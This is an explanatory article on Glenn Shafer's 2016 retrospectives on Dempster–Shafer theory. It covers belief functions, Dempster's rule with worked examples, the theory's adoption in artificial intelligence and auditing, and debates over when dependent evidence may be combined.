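# Glenn Shafer's 2016 retrospectives on Dempster–Shafer theory and Dempster's rule

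## The 2016 papers and the theory they look back on

Dempster–Shafer theory is a mathematical method for judging how strongly evidence supports the possible answers to a question, and for combining evidence from several sources. Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, worked out its main ideas in the 1960s. Glenn Shafer, who had taken Dempster's course as a student, rebuilt them as a general theory of evidence in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Unlike ordinary probability, which requires a person to divide all of their belief among the possible answers, the theory lets them leave some of it uncommitted, so balanced evidence is represented differently from no evidence. Engineers, auditors and artificial intelligence researchers later adopted the theory.

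In December 2016 the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* marked the fortieth anniversary of Shafer's book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* with a special issue. It contains an editorial by Thierry Denœux, the journal's editor, followed by four pieces by Shafer (dblp, *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning, Volume 79*, 2016). Shafer wrote the only new piece, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), at Denœux's invitation. It looks back on how he came to write the book and what became of its ideas. The other three had gone unpublished for decades.

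The oldest is "Dempster's rule of combination", which grew from the second half of the dissertation Shafer submitted at Princeton in May 1973. At the end of 1976 he sent a paper drawn from the first half to the *Annals of Probability*, which printed it in 1979. He then wrote up the second half for the same journal. The editor rejected it, saying that the mathematics was probably fine but too few readers would be interested. Another journal also rejected it. About ten years later James Bezdek, who launched the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* in 1987, encouraged him to submit it there. By then the paper lacked a good deal of newer mathematics, and one referee complained that "Shafer only knows what Shafer has done." Shafer conceded the point and set the paper aside.

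Shafer finished "Constructive decision theory", on choosing actions when beliefs and goals both lack fine detail, in December 1982. Its appendix grew into a separate 1986 article, but the paper itself never appeared. "The problem of dependent evidence", from 1984, shows by example in four printed pages how to re-sort dependent items of evidence into independent ones. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence rejected it for that year's meeting. A notice of the special issue in The Reasoner (2016) dates all three papers to the 1980s. That is right for these two, but by Shafer's account the paper on the rule had already received its first rejections about a decade before Bezdek's journal began.

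### From upper and lower probabilities to degrees of belief

Dempster started from a puzzle left by the statistician R. A. Fisher. Suppose an instrument reads 10.3 and its errors follow a known distribution. The true value equals the reading minus the error. Fisher's "fiducial" argument was to go on believing the distribution of errors after seeing the reading, which gives a distribution for the true value without using prior probabilities.

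The argument needs continuous data, as a coin toss shows. Let θ be the coin's unknown chance of heads, and let u be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the coin landing heads whenever u is no greater than θ. If the coin lands heads, someone who still believes that u was uniform knows only that θ lies between u and 1, so each value of u corresponds to an interval of values for θ rather than a single value.

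With probability 1/2, u is at least one half, and then θ must be too. With probability 1, the interval from u to 1 contains some values that large, so θ could be at least one half. Dempster called 1/2 the lower probability that θ is at least one half, and 1 the upper probability. The coin is the simplest case of a model he published in 1966 for data with any number of categories.

Shafer began studying these papers intensively in the summer of 1971. He recalls that by the autumn his interest had moved from statistical inference to the calculus of belief within it. He found the usual rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances, but not for degrees of belief. The nineteenth-century logician W. F. Donkin had written that the theory of probabilities concerns how to distribute belief, and Shafer took this literally. If belief comes in portions, some portions might go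 to single hypotheses and others only to groups of them.

Shafer's dissertation renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and gave axioms for them. "Lower probability" more commonly means the smallest probability an event has across a set of candidate probability distributions, and the phrase suggests that one of the candidates is the true one. In his 1992 article *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer explained that he had chosen the term "belief function" to avoid that reading.

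### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory begins with a frame of discernment, a list of mutually exclusive possible answers to a question, one of which is true. The list must be detailed enough to express what the evidence supports. If the clues at a burglary suggest an inside job, the frame must distinguish insiders from outsiders.

Evidence then gives each set of answers a mass, which is the portion of belief committed to that set and to nothing more specific. Masses are never negative and sum to 1, and the empty set has mass 0. Denœux's *Theory of belief functions* gives the example of a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness saw the killer leave in the dark and can say only that it was a man, and this witness is drunk 20% of the time. The set {Peter, John} therefore gets mass 0.8 and the whole frame gets 0.2. None of the 0.2 goes to Mary in particular, because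 the witness did not accuse her.

Two numbers for any set of answers A follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A)

The first is the degree of belief in A, and the rule that assigns it to every set is a belief function. The second is the plausibility of A, the degree of belief A would have if all the mass compatible with A were assigned to it. In the murder case, the belief that the killer is Peter or John is 0.8. For Peter alone, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1, because the witness's evidence neither favors him over John nor rules him out. For Mary, belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.2.

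Dempster–Shafer theory represents complete ignorance by assigning all the mass to the whole frame. Any proposition the frame leaves open then has belief 0, and so does its denial. Probability theory has no equivalent, because the probabilities of a proposition and its denial must total 1. Assigning 1/2 to each would describe ignorance in the same way as a well-tested fair coin.

The simplest belief function that carries any information is the simple support function, which puts mass p on one set and the remaining 1 − p on the whole frame. It suits testimony from a single witness of uncertain reliability. In the lecture slides *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) imagines that his friend Betty, whom he considers reliable with probability 0.9, tells him that a tree limb fell on his car. A limb fell if she is reliable, but may or may not have fallen if she isn't. This link between her reliability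 and the possible answers is called a compatibility relation, and it turns a probability about Betty into degrees of belief about the car. Her word alone justifies a 0.9 degree of belief that a limb fell and a zero degree of belief that none did, leaving 0.1 uncommitted.

### Dempster's rule at work

Dempster's rule combines two belief functions on the same frame, provided that the evidence behind them is independent, a condition many readers found hard to apply. It multiplies each mass from the first source by each mass from the second and gives the product to the answers that the two sets have in common. In the notation of Martin (2010), in *Theory of belief functions*, the result for any non-empty set A is

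m(A) = [1 / (1 − k)] × the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A

where k is the total of the products whose sets have no answer in common. Dividing by 1 − k is normalization: the rule discards the mass that falls on contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to total 1. If k equals 1, the sources contradict each other completely and the rule gives no answer.

Now let a second friend, Sally, also speak about the car, and take her to be reliable with probability 0.8. There are four combinations.

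| Who is reliable | Product | If both say a limb fell | If Sally says none fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | A limb fell | Impossible |
| Betty only | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | A limb fell | A limb fell |
| Sally only | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | A limb fell | No limb fell |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Either answer | Either answer |

When both friends say a limb fell, the claim is true if at least one of them is reliable, so belief that a limb fell is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. The remaining 0.02 is uncommitted.

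When Betty and Sally contradict each other, they cannot both be reliable, so the rule discards the 0.72 probability that both are and keeps the remaining 0.28. Dividing the surviving products by 0.28 gives 0.643 for Betty's claim, 0.286 for Sally's, and 0.071 uncommitted. Some later theorists, including Philippe Smets, avoided this rescaling. In Shafer's version, each friend is reliable with probability 0.9. Agreement then gives their claim a degree of belief of 0.99, while contradiction gives each side 9/19 and leaves 1/19 uncommitted.

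The calculation for agreeing witnesses is far older than the theory. George Hooper, an English bishop, published it in 1699, and *The combination of evidence* (Shafer, 1986) traces it to the 1680s. Hooper also had a rule for secondhand testimony. If Betty reports only that Sally said a limb fell, the report counts only if both are reliable, and belief drops to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is now called discounting, which moves part of a source's mass to the whole frame to allow for the source's unreliability. Here, Sally's statement is discounted to allow for doubt about Betty's report of it.

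Real problems need larger frames. Shafer's favourite example is the farmhouse in Kansas where he lived in 1978. It had grown in stages, and he wanted to know which of two adjoining sections came first, the one with a concrete floor or the one with an oak floor. Three yes-or-no questions about the floors and the partition between them gave eight combinations, and he ruled out one. Five clues each became a simple support function on the remaining seven:

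- the partition was probably once an outside wall (0.80);
- the footing under it seemed to be part of the concrete floor (0.98);
- the footing under the oak floor looked too weak for an outside wall (0.50);
- stubs in the attic might have been rafters for the concrete section (0.80);
- a neighbour thought the original building had been a quarry office (0.08).

Each of the five clues either counts or does not, which makes 32 products. One of the seven possibilities fits all five clues, so no product is contradictory and none has to be discarded. The first two clues together put 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 on that possibility, in which the concrete section came first. The other three raise the total belief that it came first to 0.98. Only the attic stubs and the neighbour's remark supported that conclusion on their own, and Shafer gave the remark almost no weight.

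### Weights of evidence

The 1976 book started as an article on a narrower subject, the weight of evidence. When a simple support function gives degree of belief p to a proposition, Shafer called −log(1 − p) the weight of evidence for it. The testimony of a perfectly reliable witness would therefore have infinite weight. When two witnesses agree, Dempster's rule multiplies their uncommitted masses, so their weights, being logarithmic, add. With natural logarithms, Betty contributes 2.30 and Sally 1.61. The sum is 3.91, or −log(0.02), which corresponds to a belief of 0.98.

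Shafer wanted to know what happens to these weights when someone refines the frame by looking at a problem in more detail. He conjectured that the total weight of evidence against a proposition would be at least as great in the finer frame as in the coarser one. To explain why this mattered, he had to set out belief functions, Dempster's rule and the idea of refinement, and the explanation grew into a book. Nevin Zhang later proved the main point of the conjecture, but few people noticed. In *Foreword*, written for a later collection on the theory, Shafer admitted he was dismayed that he still found it difficult to interest people in weights of evidence.

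### The aim of the paper on the rule

The book covered only finite frames because the conjecture concerned them. The dissertation had been more ambitious, as was the paper that the *Annals of Probability* refused. Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard foundation of probability, apply to any space of possibilities, finite or infinite, and Shafer wanted a theory of belief that did too. A table of masses is not general enough for this. In the coin example, belief is spread over infinitely many intervals, one for each value of u, and no single interval has any mass.

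He called his solution an allocation of probability. It treats portions of belief as objects in their own right and maps each portion to the most specific proposition it is committed to. *Allocations of Probability* (Shafer 1979), the published half of the dissertation, rests on the theorem that every belief function can be represented this way. Shafer discovered a couple of years after defending the dissertation that the French mathematician André Revuz had published that theorem in 1955. The unpublished half treated Dempster's rule at the same level of generality. Shafer describes its purpose as giving belief functions an interpretation and a mathematics independent of probability theory.

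He came to think they needed neither. Around 1980, prompted by the psychologists David Krantz and Amos Tversky, he began to explain degrees of belief through canonical examples, which are idealized cases with known probabilities, used to measure the strength of real evidence. In the general case, a sender picks a code at random, with known probabilities, and the message means something different under each code. A receiver who does not know which code the sender picked still believes the codes' probabilities and assigns each one to what the message would mean under that code. With two such messages, the codes are drawn independently, so their probabilities multiply. Both decoded statements must hold, so conditioning in the usual way removes any pair of codes whose statements conflict, and the result is Dempster's rule.

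Krantz pointed out to Shafer that this had brought him back close to where Dempster began. If the combining can be done among the codes, where ordinary probability applies, a separate mathematics of combination is unnecessary. Shafer says this is why he never found the time to revise the paper for Bezdek's referees.

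## What Shafer thought had succeeded and what had gone wrong

Shafer became known for the elementary book he wrote to explain a conjecture, while the general mathematics he cared about in 1973 found few readers. He later decided that he had done something right by accident. He remembered the mathematician Richard Hamming telling a doctoral class at Princeton that anyone who wants citations should leave some of a topic for others to work on. Shafer's book required no more than strong undergraduate mathematics and left implementation to its readers. He wrote, "My rules seemed newly made up; others could make up some more."

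He thought the book's introductory chapters had attracted people. They challenged Bayesian orthodoxy and offered plain words for partial belief and ignorance, a simple way to discount a doubtful source, and small worked examples of Dempster's rule. The conjecture that had prompted the book played little part. Aldrich, Dawid and colleagues, in their short biography *Glenn Shafer* (2022), also credit the explanation of the rule and put the resulting citations in the tens of thousands. Marketing cannot account for the book's success. Shafer chose Princeton University Press, which sold a paperback for about $10, over Wiley, which would have charged about $20, and he insisted on taking no royalties. When the paperback ran out in the 1980s, the press told bookshops that the book was out of print, although it still had hardcovers.

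### Artificial intelligence takes up the theory

For five years the book was reviewed, but almost no one used its theory. Then, in August 1981, three papers at an artificial intelligence conference in Vancouver recommended the theory as a way to reason under uncertainty. Jeff Barnett of Northrop called it "the Dempster–Shafer theory", and the name stuck. Tom Garvey's group at the research institute SRI called it evidential reasoning. Leonard Friedman of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory suggested using it in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, such as MYCIN for infections and PROSPECTOR for mineral deposits.

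By Shafer's account, all three groups had learned of the book from John Lowrance, a doctoral student in Massachusetts who gave a job talk at the Californian laboratories in 1980. Lowrance later built a system for American intelligence agencies that combined analysts' ratings by Dempster's rule. In his foreword, Shafer credited artificial intelligence with freeing belief functions from the statisticians' assumption that a numerical degree of belief must be either a frequency or a betting rate.

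The theory was immediately difficult to use on a computer because so many sets might carry mass. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and the number of sets of those combinations has more than 300 digits. In 1984 Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe at Stanford sent Shafer a method that avoided this problem by approximating when the hypotheses formed a tree. Shafer saw that the approximation was unnecessary. He and Prakash Shenoy, a colleague at the University of Kansas business school, then found that they could reduce the computation in the same way for a much wider range of problems.

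The idea is to keep each calculation local. Suppose some evidence links questions A and B, other evidence links B and C, and someone wants a degree of belief about C. They can combine the evidence about A and B, drop A by working out what the result implies for B alone, and combine only that with the evidence about B and C. They never need a table covering all three questions. Shenoy and Shafer set out the conditions under which this gives the right answer. The order and grouping of combinations must not matter, nor must the order of dropping questions. Dropping a question before combining must also give the same result as dropping it afterwards, provided the other evidence does not involve that question.

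Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, was developing a similar scheme for Bayesian probabilities at the time. Shenoy and Shafer pointed out in 1986 that it was a special case of theirs. A probability distribution is a belief function with all its mass on single answers, and learning B amounts to combining that distribution with a belief function that puts mass 1 on B. Dempster's rule then discards everything outside B and rescales the rest, which gives A the probability P(A and B)/P(B), the Bayesian answer. However, belief functions can require many more numbers than probability distributions. A question with ten possible answers needs ten probabilities, but a belief function on it may have as many as 1,023 masses.

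Auditing suited the theory better. Shafer worked on it with Raj Srivastava, a physicist turned accountant, with support from the foundation of the accounting firm KPMG. Auditors do some statistical sampling, but most of their evidence involves no statistical model. They read contracts, interview managers, inspect controls and write to customers, and then have to reach one opinion. Their checks may give 0.7 support to an account being correct and no support to its being wrong, and a belief function can represent this. The profession's standard advice also resembled Hooper's seventeenth-century rules for witnesses. Under it, auditors multiply the risk that an error occurs by the risk that the company's controls miss it and the risk that their own tests miss it, much as Hooper multiplied the doubts about two witnesses.

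### The Kansas house, analysed twice

Shafer presented the farmhouse example at a philosophy of science meeting in 1978 and published it in *Two Theories of Probability* (1981). He analyzed its five clues with both belief functions and Bayesian methods. The belief-function analysis gave 0.98 to the concrete section and nothing to the oak one.

Shafer had come across several of the clues by chance. He noticed the stubs in the attic while checking whether the partition held up the roof, and the weak footing while attending to the plumbing. Each degree of support was a judgement about one such clue. He gave 0.2 to his elderly neighbour's hesitant memory of a quarry office and 0.4 to his own guess that such an office would have had a concrete floor, and multiplied them to get 0.08. The 0.80 he gave to the partition having been the outside wall was the share of his belief that he was willing to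 commit, given his imperfect understanding of how people enlarge houses. He did not think that builders replace such walls a fifth of the time, and would have guessed much less often.

The Bayesian analysis required a starting probability for each of the seven possibilities. Shafer based these on the clue about the partition, but he could not reuse 0.80, because the other 0.20 would now be the probability that someone had replaced the wall. He raised the figure to 0.96 and divided it equally among the three possibilities in which the partition was the outside wall, so each got 0.32 and the other four got 0.01 each. For each remaining clue, he had to judge how many times more likely it would be under some possibilities than under the rest.

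| Clue | Degree of support | Bayesian judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The partition was probably an outside wall | 0.80 | Prior probability 0.96 |
| It seems to rest on the concrete floor | 0.98 | 100 times likelier if it does |
| The footing under the oak floor looks weak | 0.50 | Twice as likely if that floor never supported an outside wall |
| The attic has stubs of possible rafters | 0.80 | 100 times likelier if a roof over the concrete section ended there |
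| A neighbour remembers a quarry office | 0.08 | 1.5 times likelier if the concrete section came first |

In the one possibility that fits every clue, the concrete section came first, and the partition rests on its floor and was its outside wall. Its score is 0.32 × 100 × 2 × 100 × 1.5 = 9,600, out of a total of about 9,998 for all seven, so its probability is 0.96. The four possibilities in which the concrete section came first have a total probability of 0.9998. The slides for Shafer's 2016 talk give this total as 0.98, but the probabilities in their table add up to 0.9998.

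Shafer disliked the Bayesian analysis for three reasons. The equal division gave the concrete section a prior probability of 0.66, although he had meant to be neutral. He wanted to allow for an explanation of the attic stubs that he had not thought of, but could not see how to turn that possibility into a probability of finding the stubs. He also felt that the ratios only expressed his sense of how strong each clue was, and did not answer the question they appeared to address.

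Changing the prior to meet the complaint about it makes little difference to the result. If one keeps the 0.96 but shifts probability among the three possibilities so that concrete and oak each start at 0.50, the answer falls only to 0.9997. Caution about the clues matters more. Support of 0.80 for a claim gives the claim a plausibility of 1 and its denial a plausibility of 0.20, a ratio of 5 to 1. Converted this way, the supports for the last four clues become ratios of 50, 2, 5 and about 1.09, and with Shafer's original prior the Bayesian answer becomes 0.994. So a Bayesian can be cautious too, although Shafer could still object that he has no reason to think the stubs are exactly five times as likely on one story as on the other.

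Shafer's broader objection concerned evidence that nobody expected. The usual arguments for Bayesian conditioning assume that a person had a probability for the evidence before it arrived. Bayesians told him to imagine someone who had foreseen the clues in his example. He replied that the probability of the evidence depends on how finely one describes it, down to the number and size of the blocks under the floor, and that he did not know how much of this detail had influenced him. He acknowledged that comparing two hypotheses largely avoids this problem, since the detail affects both probabilities alike.

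The example is better evidence about convenience than about accuracy. None of the clues conflict, so it does not test how Dempster's rule handles disagreement, as Shafer noted. He reports no independent check on which section came first. He called himself "morally certain" of the answer before doing any arithmetic, which arguably fits 0.9998 better than 0.98. He concluded only that, in some examples at least, belief functions require judgements that are more natural.

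### Reinvention, neglect and misuse

The book won readers because it looked complete and new, but for the same reason people who picked it up in the late 1980s saw little need to find out what had come before it. Shafer recalls that many who used, extended or criticised the theory did not know that he and others had discussed their questions five or ten years earlier. His example is Tom Strat, an able researcher at SRI, who presented continuous belief functions as an invention at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 meeting. Neither Strat nor his reviewers knew that most earlier work, apart from the book, had concentrated on the continuous case.

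In his foreword, Shafer also complains that researchers were so scattered across disciplines, meetings and journals that they often did not know of one another's work. They did not even share a vocabulary. Philippe Smets, who led much of the European research from Brussels, spoke of transferring belief, while Jürg Kohlas in Switzerland called the subject a theory of hints. The *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* gradually gave them a common place to publish.

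Shafer includes himself among the people who did not read enough. By the late 1980s he felt that he had said what he had to say and was repeating himself, and he did not keep up with the large volume of new work. He also regrets his tone, though he was provoked. In 1986 the statistician John Pratt wrote that trying to justify departures from Bayesian decision theory as rational was "a waste of time". Amos Tversky advised Shafer to take such attacks in stride, since he had challenged a tradition with passionate followers. Shafer instead sometimes became more strident, especially in book reviews, and he wonders whether this is why the physicist E. T. Jaynes called him a "fanatical anti-Bayesian".

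In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000), Smets wrote that uncritical, and often inappropriate, use of Dempster's rules of conditioning and combination explains most of the errors in the literature. He blamed the name "Dempster–Shafer theory" for obscuring the differences between several models. These models can describe a person's present beliefs with the same numbers but require different changes to those beliefs when new information arrives, so a rule that suits one model may be wrong for another.

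Smets held Shafer partly responsible. The 1976 book had presented degrees of belief without relying on probability, but Shafer's later papers often explained them through random sets and upper and lower probabilities. A reader of both could easily think they presented the same theory. Smets had his own model to promote, and he supports the charge by citing Pearl, not by counting errors, so "most" is his impression. Still, his account explains more than Shafer's. Better knowledge of the literature would have prevented much reinvention, but an engineer still would not have known which of several interpretations the numbers in a particular program were meant to have.

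### What happened to statistics

In the early 1980s, Geoff Watson, who had supervised Shafer's dissertation, asked him, "You have a great spiel about probability, but what happened to statistics?" Dempster's original problem was statistical and began with a parametric model, a family of probability distributions of which one is supposed to govern the data. An unknown number θ identifies which one. Shafer had come to doubt this starting point because he did not see how anyone could know that the data follow some member of the family without knowing which.

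In a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1982, Shafer pointed out that many different belief functions are compatible with the same parametric model. The difficulty arises even with two coin tosses, one heads and one tails, when we ask how strongly to believe the claim that the chance of heads, θ, is at least one half. Dempster's method, as described in Cuzzolin's *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), places θ between two random numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Both numbers exceed one half with probability 1/4, and at least one does with probability 3/4, so the claim has belief 1/4 and plausibility 3/4.

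Shafer's book used a simpler method based on likelihood, the probability that each value of θ gives to the data. The plausibility of a value is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood. For the two tosses that is 4θ(1 − θ), which peaks at one half. Values just below one half are therefore almost fully plausible, and the claim gets belief 0 and plausibility 1. But applying the same method to each toss separately and combining the results by Dempster's rule gives 1/4 and 3/4 again. Cuzzolin lists this mismatch as a major objection to the likelihood approach.

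In 1982 Shafer answered that the choice among belief functions should depend on the evidence for the model itself. Long experience with each of several diseases might justify one belief function, and a well-established distribution of measurement errors might justify another. Scanty evidence might justify nothing better than the likelihood method, despite its faults. In retrospect he thought the paper had a more drastic underlying message, that nobody ever really has evidence that justifies a parametric model, so it would be better to look at the evidence people do have. He wrote that the paper felt "almost like a farewell" to mathematical statistics. Belief functions then lay largely dormant in that field for decades while Bayesian computation flourished.

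By 2016 Shafer saw signs of a revival, and traced it to a problem with Bayesian models that have huge numbers of parameters. A prior that seems uninformative about each parameter can be very informative about all of them together. For example, someone who assigns independent uniform distributions to 100 unknown quantities between 0 and 1 is then more than 99.9% sure that the average of those quantities lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu, and separately Jan Hannig and his collaborators, were developing fiducial and Dempster–Shafer methods that avoid such priors and have good properties for particular parameters of interest.

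That work has continued. Martin and Liu's approach, called inferential models, adds a guarantee about error rates. *Possibilistic Radial Transport for Approximate IM Inference* (2026) explains that the approach ranks parameter values by likelihood and then calibrates the ranking against the data that the model would produce. If ten tosses of a coin all give heads, the relative likelihood that the coin is fair is 1/1,024. But a fair coin would give a result that extreme, all heads or all tails, with probability 2/1,024, which becomes its plausibility. With this calibration, the true value of θ has a plausibility of 5% or less in at most 5% of samples. Martin's review of the subject, *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2026.

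The guarantee holds only if the parametric model is right, so the revival depends on the assumption that Shafer had questioned. He raised this point in 2016, suggesting that statisticians should ask which parts of a model they believed in the first place, and which bets on it they would safely offer, before deciding what to keep believing about it after seeing the data. His work since then has stayed with betting. In *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), he proposes testing a hypothesis by betting against it, with the bet stated in advance, and does not use belief functions for this.

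### The field in 2026

Others have continued to work on the theory. The Belief Functions and Applications Society, whose founding meeting Shafer and Dempster attended in 2010, scheduled its ninth conference for October 2026 in Nanjing. The call for papers on the society's *BELIEF 2026* page particularly emphasizes machine learning and statistical inference. Thierry Denœux, one of the conference's programme chairs, is working on a broader theory. In the original theory, each possible meaning of the evidence picks out a set of answers, and an answer is either in the set or outside it. In *Generalised Evidence Theory* (2025), Denœux replaces these sets with fuzzy sets, to which an answer can partly belong, making Dempster–Shafer theory a special case.

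Engineers are still inventing new rules. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) proposes another way to handle sources that strongly disagree, adding to the many modified methods that already exist for this problem. *InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a system that builds belief functions from retrieved documents and users' answers, with examples from medicine and law. To keep the calculations manageable, it allows mass only on single answers, a few pairs and the whole frame. Its documents may share sources, in which case Dempster's rule would count the same evidence twice.

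## When evidence may be combined

Shafer's 1976 book allows Dempster's rule only for belief functions that rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and only if the frame captures how those bodies interact. In Shafer's burglary example, one clue points to an insider and another to a tall burglar. An insider might have had a stool to stand on, which would weaken the clue about height, so the frame must distinguish cases with and without a stool. Once it does, someone can assess the two clues separately even though one affects what the other means.

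The book gives no formal test of whether evidence is distinct. In his analysis of the Kansas house, Shafer wrote that it was "merely a judgment" that his clues interacted only through the frame. He accepted that another person might suspect that a single basic misunderstanding about houses lay behind his readings of both the weak footing and the attic stubs. If so, both readings could be wrong together, and multiplying the doubts about them would make the evidence look stronger than it was.

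### Seidenfeld's objection

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld responded to that analysis at the 1978 meeting where Shafer presented it. In his published comments, *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* (Seidenfeld 1981), he welcomed the use of zero belief on both sides of a question to represent ignorance, but he thought Dempster's rule was a serious defect.

Shafer's most damaging example concerns two measuring instruments. Each instrument's errors follow a bell curve with a known mean and spread, and the only unknown is how strongly the two instruments' errors are correlated. Either instrument's list of errors, taken alone, is no evidence about the correlation, because the list would have the same distribution whatever the correlation was. The belief function based on each list therefore puts all its mass on the whole frame, and Dempster's rule combines the two into a belief function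 that does the same. This loses all the relevant information, because anyone who compares the lists side by side can see whether the errors rise and fall together.

*The problem of dependency* describes a standard view that dependence makes evidence redundant, so ignoring it makes people overconfident. Seidenfeld's example of the instruments shows that ignoring dependence can also make them underconfident.

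He also gave an example of overconfidence. Someone flips a bent coin many times and writes summaries of the results, such as the share of heads in the first ten flips or in every third flip. Each summary gives a different belief function about the coin's bias, and combining them by Dempster's rule would treat each one as new evidence, even though the total numbers of flips and heads already contain all the information the flips provide about the bias.

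A Bayesian can handle both cases with one formula. For data x and y and a hypothesis θ,

P(x and y given θ) = P(x given θ) × P(y given x and θ)

Any dependence between x and y appears in the last factor. If y repeats x, that factor is 1 under every hypothesis, so y changes nothing. For the instruments, it contains all the information about the correlation. Seidenfeld concluded that dependent evidence is at most a practical difficulty for Bayesians, whereas Shafer's theory does not permit its use. Bayesian theory at least has "the machinery for deciding" whether data are independent. He asked how he was to know that the attic stubs and the neighbour's memory were independent and, if they were not, how he should reformulate the evidence so that the rule applied.

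Statistical independence is not enough to make Dempster's rule safe either. Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, worked out which ways of turning observations into belief functions allow statisticians to combine independent observations by the rule. The likelihood method in Shafer's book is not one of them, so it gave two different answers for the same pair of coin tosses.

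### Bayes's two arguments

Shafer replied that the mathematics cannot be used to decide whether it should be applied, and that Bayesian conditioning also requires an intuitive judgement of independence. He identified where this judgement enters in Thomas Bayes's posthumous essay on probability. Bayes gave two arguments for changing the probability of A to P(A and B)/P(B) on learning B.

One argument, for the third proposition in the essay, applies when a game settles B before A. A ticket that pays $1 if both events happen is worthless if B fails. If B happens, the ticket becomes a bet on A alone, at some price x that the game fixes. Its fair price at the start is therefore P(B) × x. This must also equal P(A and B), so x is P(A and B)/P(B).

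Bayes's fifth proposition covers the case where A is settled first, out of sight, and we then learn that B has happened. A bet on A that is called off if B does not happen still has the fair price P(A and B)/P(B). But that price was fair before we learned about B, and to keep using it we have to judge that our learning about B was independent of the uncertainties in the bet. In *Bayes's Two Arguments for The Rule of Conditioning*, Shafer (1982) concluded that the argument for the third proposition becomes rigorous if a branching tree represents the order of events, but that the argument for the fifth fails.

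An example with two coins shows why the judgement matters. The coins land out of sight, and we learn that at least one shows heads. If we asked someone who had seen both coins whether there was a head, and they said yes, the probability of two heads is 1/3. If someone looked at one coin at random and told us it showed heads, the probability is 1/2. Conditioning on "at least one head" gives 1/3 in both cases, so it is wrong in the second. We need a protocol, which is a rule fixed in advance for what new information may arrive and when.

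Everyday evidence usually comes without a protocol. Shafer pointed out that Bayesians themselves decide which evidence to treat as "old", and use for prior probabilities, and which to treat as "new". They often look for the "old" evidence after obtaining the "new". In the lecture slides *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, Shafer (2008) held that any probability judgement outside a repetitive structure needs judgements of independence.

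This answers only half of Seidenfeld's objection. He was wrong to suggest that Bayesians can leave the judgement to their formulas. But a Bayesian who judges two items of evidence to be dependent can still use the formula above with a different last factor, if there is some basis for that number, whereas someone using Dempster's rule must reorganize the evidence.

### Deriving the rule from coded messages

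Shafer needed to say more exactly what he was asking people to judge, so he used his canonical example of the randomly coded message. His 1992 version divides the sender's work between two people. Betty knows the answer to a question and chooses a true statement about it, and Sally encodes the statement with a code she draws at random. As before, each possible meaning of the message gets the probability of the code that yields it.

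Jane now supplies a second true statement, which Sally encodes with another code that she draws independently. In the murder example, the suspects are Peter, John and Mary. Betty's message decodes to "Peter did it" under one code and "John or Mary did it" under the other. Jane's message decodes to "Peter or John did it" under one code and "Mary did it" under the other. Each code has probability 1/2, so each pair of codes has probability 1/4.

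| Betty's message | Jane's message | Both together | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | Peter or John | Peter | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Peter | Mary | Impossible | 1/4 | 0 |
| John or Mary | Peter or John | John | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| John or Mary | Mary | Mary | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both statements are true, so Sally cannot have used the pair of codes that leaves no answer. Rescaling the probabilities of the other three pairs gives the result of Dempster's rule.

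The derivation requires that Sally draw the codes independently and that nothing systematically bias how the messages interact. In particular, Betty must choose her statement without knowing which code Sally will use. If she knew, she might choose a statement that decoded to something false under most of the other codes. Shafer thought that even knowing the codes' probabilities might let her make the rescaling misleading. A choice that misleads us by accident does not matter in the same way, because her next message will be about something else.

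### The three prisoners

An old probability puzzle tests the conditions. Art, Bob and Carl are prisoners. Art knows that one of them will die, and he gives each a probability of 1/3. The guard knows which one it is but may not tell Art his own fate. Art persuades the guard to name one prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl.

If Art simply conditions on Carl's release, his probability of dying rises to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives the same answer, because conditioning on the set {Art, Bob} is a special case of the rule. But Art would also have reached 1/2 if the guard had named Bob, so asking the question would have made his death look more likely whatever the answer.

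To do better, Art has to model how the guard chooses. If Bob is to die, the guard must name Carl. If Carl is to die, he must name Bob. If Art is to die, he can name either, and we can call the probability that he names Carl q. Then

P(Art dies, given that the guard names Carl) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q)

With q = 1/2 the result is 1/3, so the guard's answer has not changed Art's prospects. The naive answer of 1/2 is right only if q = 1, meaning the guard names Carl whenever he can.

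The draws behind the two items of evidence are trivially independent, since the guard's statement has only one possible meaning. The no-bias condition fails, however, because the guard always picks a set that contains Art, whoever is to die. In the coded-message story, the compatibility relations come from what Betty and Jane happen to say on one occasion, whereas here the draw that chooses the victim settles the answer itself every time. Shafer argues that the guard's statement alone must then meet the requirement of being unbiased.

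Enlarging the frame to record both who dies and whom the guard names does not help. Art's 1/3 belief that he will die now covers two possibilities, that the guard names Bob and that the guard names Carl. Hearing "Carl" eliminates the 1/3 belief that Carl will die but is compatible with the 1/3 beliefs for Art and Bob, so rescaling gives 1/2 again. The rule is still wrong, even though the frame now lists every way the evidence could interact. If the 1976 requirement is read as advice about choosing a frame, Art could have followed it and still made this mistake.

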